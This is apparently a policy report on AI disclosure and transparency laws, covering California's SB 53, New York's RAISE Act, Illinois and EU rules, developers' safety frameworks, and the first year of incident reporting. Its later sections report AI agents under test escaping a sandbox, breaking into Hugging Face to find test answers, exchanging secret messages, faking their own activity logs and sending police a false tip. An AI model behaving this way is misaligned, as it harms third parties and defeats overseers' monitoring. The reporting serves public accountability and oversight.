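| Medical-device reports | Mostly the manufacturer's judgement of an event | Limited | The FDA | Possible FDA action |
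| UK algorithm register | Each department's own search | None outside government | Unclear | Possible loss of new funding |

A disclosure rule's coverage should depend on a fact that outsiders can establish, such as the number of employees or the existence of a restaurant. A missing document is then evidence of a breach, which is seldom the case under the UK register or the three American regimes for algorithms.

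An independent check matters because people who report on themselves can comply with every instruction and still mislead. The pollution inventory met the coverage condition better than any algorithm register, but its figures still had to be checked against the air monitors. The check also has to be reliable, as New York's inconsistent restaurant inspections show.

Disclosure works only if someone can act on the information at the time, such as a diner choosing a restaurant or a regulator with the power to order a recall. Few readers of New York's audits or the federal inventories were in that position.

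Protecting reporters matters most when reporting means admitting fault. The evidence for this comes from one case, since only the aviation system clearly offers such protection. Protection also makes it harder to punish wrongdoing, which is why the aviation system excludes accidents and crimes.

Finally, staying silent has to leave a party worse off than disclosing. The British funding rule and the aviation scheme both achieve this to some extent without large fines, by denying those who stay silent something they want.

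These conditions come from a handful of well-known regimes, and nobody has tested them separately. They are better at explaining whether a rule produces information than whether it reduces harm. Restaurant grading meets most of them, but the best available evidence shows no effect on illness.

### Predictions for frontier developers

Applied to the safety frameworks and incident reports that states now require of frontier developers, this record leads to four predictions:

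1. The required documents will appear.
2. Their content will shrink towards the legal minimum.
3. Incident reports will be rare, and outsiders will be unable to interpret the silence.
4. Outsiders will find problems before the regulator does.

Only a few companies train models large enough for these laws, and journalists, researchers and competitors all know their names, so a missing framework would be about as visible as a missing grade on a restaurant door. The largest social media platforms in the EU are in a similar position. The Digital Services Act requires them to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, and they do, but the contents are flawed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) assesses the reports for consistency, completeness and formatting, and notes that analysts generally cannot reconstruct what a platform leaves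 out. If a large frontier developer published no framework for months and nobody objected, the first prediction would be wrong.

The second prediction rests partly on a side effect of the law. California's statute requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a precise promise, such as a named test with a numerical threshold, creates a legal risk that a vague one does not. Lawyers will presumably advise developers to be vague. New York's employers faced a similar risk, and most of their audits contained little beyond the required tables. Exceptions include the New York children's services agency, which described its risk model in far more detail than it had to. Developers also have commercial reasons to look careful, because their customers include banks and governments. Frameworks that become more specific over successive versions, with thresholds an outsider could check, would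 count against this prediction.

A state that received no incident reports in a year would have trouble telling whether developers had few incidents or reported few of them. Suppose a hypothetical state has five developers, and each has a reportable incident once every ten years on average and always reports it. The state should then expect half a report a year. If incidents happen independently, the chance of receiving none in a given year is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. If each developer instead averages one incident a year but reports only one in ten, the expected number of reports and the chance of receiving none are the same.

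The public will not see California's reports, and the law defines incidents so narrowly that there should be few reports even if every developer is honest. Many reports of near misses would count against the prediction, as would a requirement that developers confirm each year that they had no incidents.

The last prediction is based on the earlier cases, in which journalists, academics and outside auditors found most of the known problems. Restaurants are the main exception, because inspectors visit them regularly and usually find the problems first. A state office with its own technical staff and a right to inspect could be another exception.

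### How frontier AI differs

Frontier developers should in some respects be easier to hold to account than New York's employers. The laws define coverage mainly by the computing power used in training, which doesn't depend on how a developer describes its model. Outsiders can only estimate that figure, but there is little doubt that the best-known companies are covered. Anyone with an account can also test a released model for dangerous abilities, whereas a job applicant cannot run a recruiter's software. Outsiders cannot do this with models that a company uses only internally.

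Other differences suggest that disclosure will work less well for frontier AI. A restaurant inspector can compare thousands of kitchens and learn which faults make people sick, but catastrophic AI accidents are rare or have not happened, so nobody can measure whether a framework prevents them, and there is no equivalent of the air monitor. A framework also goes out of date quickly when companies release several models a year. And the person who chooses a chatbot is seldom the person at risk from a catastrophe, so the likely readers are regulators, researchers and the developer's own staff.

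Staff may matter more here than in any of the other regimes, since they see incidents that never become public. California's law bars employers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers. Aviation's scheme instead protects people from the regulator's penalties, and a company that reports its own incident to California gets no comparable protection.

Nobody registered these four predictions before California's law took effect in January 2026. They draw on older evidence, but news of the law's first year was already public when they were written, and hindsight can influence which lessons seem important. A match with that year's events is therefore weaker support than a successful forecast, though a clear mismatch would still count against them. The first two predictions are also fairly easy to satisfy, because well-known companies usually publish what a statute clearly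 requires and almost any document can look minimal to a critic. The prediction about outsiders is the riskiest, because a competent regulator could prove it wrong within a year.

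## 2023–2026: Safety frameworks go from promise to legal duty

Frontier developers wrote their own safety frameworks for more than two years before any law required one. California has required developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027 and Illinois a year later. The three laws leave most of the content to the companies. At least two of the largest developers have responded by writing a separate document for regulators and keeping their fuller framework as a voluntary policy.

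### From pledge to statute

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. Developers usually promise that if tests show a model could, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon, they will add certain safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

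In May 2024 the leading AI companies jointly promised at a summit in Seoul to set risk thresholds, publish frameworks and follow them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 20 signatories. METR lists twelve companies that published a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Cohere and the Korean company Naver. At most 60 percent of the signatories therefore kept the promise to publish. Anyone can calculate that figure because the signatories' names are public, unlike those of the employers covered by New York's audit law.

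Some companies published their safety frameworks late. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these promises, reports that xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline. Gallagher recalls that in July 2024 two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that cut into returns.

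California's legislators first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and placed duties on companies that operate computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which emphasised transparency. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to its successor, SB 53, in July 2025 but removed it before enactment. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) lost a similar requirement and its whistleblower protections after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed and those close to existing industry practice became law.

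### Four regimes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Models over 10^25 operations, or designated by the EU's AI Office |
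| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten | More kinds of risk, including large-scale manipulation |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a public list | Every year | Notice to the Commission |
| Independent check | None required | None required | Yearly audit, published with redactions | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
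| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office for registration | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws share most of their wording. A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

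None of the three statutes specifies which abilities are dangerous, how to test for them or how strong a safeguard must be. A developer must explain how it sets its thresholds but may set them wherever it likes. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) comes closest to setting a standard for the writing itself, because it requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. The California text in AGORA has no such phrase, so a regulator in New York could object to a vague framework more easily than one in California could. The New York office may also write rules and ask for more information without new legislation.

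The state laws may not cover every well-known AI company. According to CSIS, public estimates by the research group Epoch AI in May 2026 put only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that the laws would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. But the estimates are rough, and the statutes also count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is especially hard for outsiders to estimate. Newer models have probably passed 10^26 operations as well.

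A developer that wanted to avoid the law could therefore have claimed that its models were too small, and few outsiders could have disproved it. Anthropic has no model on Epoch's list of three, but it did not try this and published a compliance framework before the California law took effect. Letting companies judge whether they are covered has done much less damage here than in New York's hiring law, possibly because the leading companies had already promised to publish frameworks and had little to gain from denying that they were large.

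### New York's register and Illinois's auditors

New York will make it easier to check which companies its law covers. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the state will publish the names of those that have filed. The statement must identify the company's main owners and give contacts who will answer official questions. If a well-known developer is missing from the list, it will either have decided that the law does not cover it or be in breach, and reporters can ask which. The list will not include every covered company, because developers still judge their own computing power, but it will show which companies accept that the law applies to them, a record New York City never had for its employers.

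According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs it. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 a year. Large developers must also share the cost of running the office. This removes one of the reasons New York City's consumer department gave for its weak enforcement of the hiring law, for which it received no new money.

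New York is still hiring staff for its AI oversight office. Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Governor Kathy Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", an idea that had helped to defeat California's earlier bill.

On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a second team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will bring cases under the RAISE Act. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit's other work includes privacy, digital scams, chatbots used by children and AI-made intimate images (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). Frontier developers may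 get only a small share of its time, because those areas will produce far more complaints. The unit sits inside the Economic Justice Division (James, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, 2026), so it can at least draw on lawyers who already sue companies.

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier-model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not tie payment to the result. It must show the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, but may forbid the auditor to copy material or take it off the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a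 summary of the findings.

Illinois's audit requirement is stronger than New York City's bias audit. The city requires auditors to calculate a fixed set of ratios, whereas an Illinois auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. Both systems let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, and both may run short of qualified people. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

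California may move the same way. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers, according to StateScoop.

Federal policy could undo these state-law duties. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of November 2026, the main federal proposal to override state AI laws was still a discussion draft.

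### Europe's larger fines

The EU's rules reach further than the state laws. The AI Act sets its main threshold at a tenth of the American figure, and its AI Office can designate smaller models that it considers dangerous. The act requires developers, in broad terms, to evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and protect models from theft, and it leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code asks for outside evaluation unless the new model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. CSIS reports that even this reduced version drew heated opposition from industry.

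Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026. The four months since then are too short a time to judge whether it will use that power. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Europe's written rules have not guaranteed good documents from European companies either. Mistral, the leading one, received a failing grade for its safety framework in the summer of 2026.

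### Who has published what

That grade comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including frameworks, using evidence the institute collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Published frameworks | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary); Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) | B− |
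| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (company policy); Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | C |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | C− |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | D |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | None | D− |
| DeepSeek | None | F |
| Mistral | No full framework | F |

All five large American developers in the index have published a framework, so the prediction that the required documents would appear has held so far. This was easy to predict because all five had published some version before the law took effect. None of the four companies without a full framework has a model on Epoch's list of three, so not publishing one is probably lawful in the American states.

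The prediction that content would shrink towards the legal minimum was less accurate. The institute found that the five American companies had published "fuller frameworks" as the American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind, for example, added sections on manipulation, models that pursue goals of their own, and internal use. Meta explained in more detail how it identifies risks. Companies under these laws are writing more, the opposite of what happened with New York's hiring audits.

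But according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger line. The reviewers also found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Such grades depend on who the reviewers are, and one of the seven, Sneha Revanur, heads Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly disputed OpenAI's compliance with California's law.

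In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, researchers scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The researchers found many commitments so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

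The scores are low partly because the study compares the companies with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But the researchers calculated that a company adopting every good practice already in use at one or more of the twelve would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors. If someone repeats the study after the New York and Illinois laws take effect, the change in scores will be better evidence about the laws than any single set of scores.

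Developers take a risk when they commit to a precise threshold. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 one week later, and it scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. Critics could see the apparent breach only because xAI had named a test and a number. This happened before the California law took effect, but a company's lawyers could easily conclude from it that vaguer wording would have been safer.

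### Two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, saying the bill would formalise practices it already followed and citing its Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before the law took effect, however, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also describes capability tiers and the company's approach to safeguards, security and incidents. Readers found the framework hard to download or copy from the portal where Anthropic posted it.

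Gallagher calls the legal document much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In her view, no one can enforce the detailed promises in the voluntary policy, only the few in the legal document. Anthropic says it keeps the two separate because the Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law requires.

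OpenAI also keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the company's frontier AI framework under California law and its public summary under the EU Code, and that it aims to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. By OpenAI's own account, then, the narrower document is the binding one. Gallagher's article, written after 20 March 2026, describes this arrangement only at Anthropic, so OpenAI's legal document probably came later.

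The companies' reasoning has some merit. If every published promise became enforceable, a cautious company would publish fewer of them, and the public would lose information. A separate voluntary policy lets a developer describe goals it is not sure it can meet. But the law enforces only the less ambitious document, so competition can lead developers to weaken the voluntary policy.

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors and a section on external review. In its index, the institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits but calls on it to restore the promise to pause.

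Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave his reasons in an account that Gallagher quotes. He wrote that the old version put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities in question. Any other conclusion might have forced it to slow down, at great commercial cost, while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

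When a company decides for itself whether a strict promise applies, it has an incentive to decide that it doesn't, as federal agencies did with the high-impact label. A company can remove that incentive by dropping the promise, as Anthropic did. An outside body could instead make the decision, leaving the promise in place, but none of the three state laws requires this before a release.

A single document would not have saved the pause commitment, because SB 53 lets a developer weaken its legal framework at any time if it publishes the new text with a justification within 30 days. In its announcement of the compliance framework, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon their practices "quietly", but the law does not stop them from doing so publicly. Anthropic made its change publicly in any case, and it lists every version in the voluntary policy, including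 four more published between April and July 2026.

The split between legal and voluntary frameworks matters more when a company breaks a promise without changing it. A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its legal framework, but the statute doesn't require it to follow a voluntary one. The statute does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A developer that claimed to be following its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore still face a penalty, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

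Google's handling of its Deep Think mode shows how hard it can be to establish a breach of even a single framework. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to the mode that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for its existing Gemini 3 Pro model. Google's framework promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, though only Google knows whether it was. If so, the public used that model for seven days with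 only its predecessor's evaluations to read.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The clearest test of California's law so far concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was treating it as capable enough to help cause significant cyber harm.

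*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument that followed. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, intended to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, breaking a promise that had been legally binding since January.

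OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

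The reply has two weaknesses. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, while the Midas Project points out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The clarification also came only with the release, so nobody outside the company could have known beforehand which reading would apply. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. She adds that OpenAI describes itself as "activating associated safeguards" in the safety report's introduction, but acknowledges on a later page that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

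The rule OpenAI describes, which requires both conditions, would make sense because safeguards against a scheming model are most useful when the model can act alone for long enough to carry out a scheme. The dispute is over whether the framework contained that rule when OpenAI released the model.

If the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI violated the statute by failing to comply with its framework, and the good-faith exception does not cover that violation. The exception might still protect any public claim by OpenAI that it had complied, provided that its reading of the ambiguous framework was reasonable.

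Under the act, only California's Attorney General can bring such a case, and a court would then have to interpret the framework. No official body reviewed the question before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public cannot tell from its answer whether one began, ended without action or never started. Gallagher, writing in the spring, still described the companies' rules as ones that nobody was making them follow.

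Because OpenAI now has a separate legal framework, a critic in a similar dispute would first have to show that a safeguard promised only in the Preparedness Framework counts under California law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a very low floor, under which a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary.

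### What a million dollars is worth

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). That quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes, so the company earned about $75,500 a minute, and a maximum fine would equal:

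$1,000,000 ÷ $75,500 ≈ 13 minutes of revenue

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would take in about every 40 minutes the $3 million that New York and Illinois can demand for a repeated violation. The EU's limit of 3 percent of annual turnover would be $1.2 billion for that company, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

The comparison somewhat overstates the weakness of the state laws. A single release could involve several violations, though the statute doesn't explain how to count them. The fine would probably be the smaller part of what a court judgment costs a developer. Banks and governments buy these models, and a developer found to have misled the public about safety could lose contracts. Other plaintiffs could also use the finding. The fine is trivial for frontier developers, but the Attorney General already knows who they are and can read their documents,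 whereas New York's employers had little reason to expect the large fine they faced.

### The case for leaving the text to the companies

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, defends the lack of detailed requirements in SB 53. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead instead. Ball was at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and now works at OpenAI, which benefits from flexible rules, though that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

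New York City's hiring law offers some support for his view, since its exact audit formula can miss unequal results among the highest scorers. A list of dangerous abilities written into a statute in 2023 would probably have needed rewriting by now. A flexible law also lets companies try different methods, and the study of twelve frameworks found good practices in different frameworks that other companies could copy.

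*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report that Ball advised on, makes the related argument that acting too early could entrench bad policy, while acting too late could leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what they say. Ziosi and colleagues consider it still undecided how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover.

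Gallagher accepts that legislators should probably not write technical standards, but she objects to leaving the job to the companies that must meet them. Her model is American accounting, where an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI in which governments set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. Such bodies could revise standards faster than a legislature, which answers much of Ball's worry about speed. But they would need experts independent of the industry, who are scarce. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to the California office that receives incident reports, and Ball to OpenAI.

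Ball's argument is about who should write the rules. It does not justify letting a company also decide whether it has kept them, which was the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex. Illinois will separate these roles from 2028, when companies will still write their own frameworks but auditors will begin checking them. Auditors will be able to fault a developer for skipping one of the ten topics or not following its own framework, but will have no official standard for deciding that a threshold is too high.

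## 2026: The first year of mandatory incident reports

California's requirement to report critical safety incidents took effect on 1 January 2026, along with its rules on safety frameworks. The best-known test of the requirement came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. State officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

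### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
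4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. If spies stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state under the first category until somebody was hurt. The second has the highest threshold, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York and Illinois define the term identically. They object that a government would already know about events this severe, so the reports would add little.

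Developers must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. They must warn an authority of imminent danger within 24 hours, but only if the event already meets the definition. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to hurt someone but had not yet done so, the 24-hour rule would apply only if the model's behaviour also fell into the fourth category.

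The report can be very short. According to the statute's text in Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's web page for it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

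California exempts incident reports from public records requests, along with developers' regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, due from January 2027, will cover only the incidents Cal OES has reviewed.

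### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model that the company was running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

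Even if OpenAI had discovered its role that same day, a 15-day deadline would have given it until 5 August, so its voluntary announcement came sooner than the law would have required. The announcement was also more detailed than the statute's short form.

### Applying the fourth category

Nobody was injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena split that category into three conditions and find each one uncertain.

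The first condition is deception against the developer. In July, there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so they might simply have used every available means to finish the task. An outside investigation published in late August found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log that the developer uses to monitor its agents comes close to the statute's wording, so this condition now looks easier to meet than it did in July.

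Next, the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better because the exclusion covers only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour itself. On KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test.

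The hardest condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential harm somewhat, and that this incident was far removed from mass injury or damage. One could reasonably argue that the break-in still demonstrated a higher risk of a larger attack. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, though on a much smaller scale than the definition requires.

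OpenAI could thus defend not reporting, and a regulator could defend the view that it had to report. The developer decides first, as New York's employers do with hiring software. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event shows increased risk, without the information a report is supposed to provide.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right. The vetoed bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and it required neither injury nor deception. But the event still had to increase the risk of a critical harm, and under either bill a company could have disputed whether it did.

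### The state's position

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. In his reported remarks, he did not explain which condition the attack failed to meet. Snow spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem. That limit is sensible in general, since AI companies face phishing and stolen passwords like any other company, and an emergency office doesn't need a report on each incident. But it is a weak defence of the result in this case, because a developer's own models had attacked another company while the developer was testing them. A rule could require reports of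 such events and still exclude ordinary breaches.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the same hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its threshold for an incident report. If that was still true in 2026, a developer that filed no reports all year could be in full compliance, but outsiders could not distinguish it from one that had hidden a reportable incident.

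Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### How the facts came out

Most of what the public knows comes from the victim, the developers, outside researchers and journalists. OpenAI allowed three researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

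The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is good evidence about how the agents behaved, but very limited evidence about how the company did. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that had disputed OpenAI's compliance earlier in the year, praised the work but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

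Reuters, the New York Times, the BBC and ABC News covered further incidents. Several appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five AI companies on 12 November. The table combines the complaint's list with other accounts.

| Public from | Event | Public source |
|---|---|---|
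| 16 July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | A different OpenAI model left its test environment and posted on GitHub | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's responsibility for the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| Soon afterwards | Similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta | The companies |
| 26 August | Detailed findings on how the OpenAI agents cooperated | METR and Redwood researchers |
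| Early September | OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May | Reuters |
| 23 September | An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health database; OpenAI agents had tried to break into a University of New Mexico digital library | BBC; New York Times |
| 12 October | An Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | ABC News, citing officials |
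| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of its agents over 80 times in testing | California Attorney General |

None of these accounts cites a report under SB 53 as its source. The advocacy groups' complaint also mentions press reports that the companies were investigating thousands of attacks and similar events. That figure probably includes many minor incidents, since it combines successful break-ins with other unauthorised behaviour, and the groups had reason to choose the largest number available.

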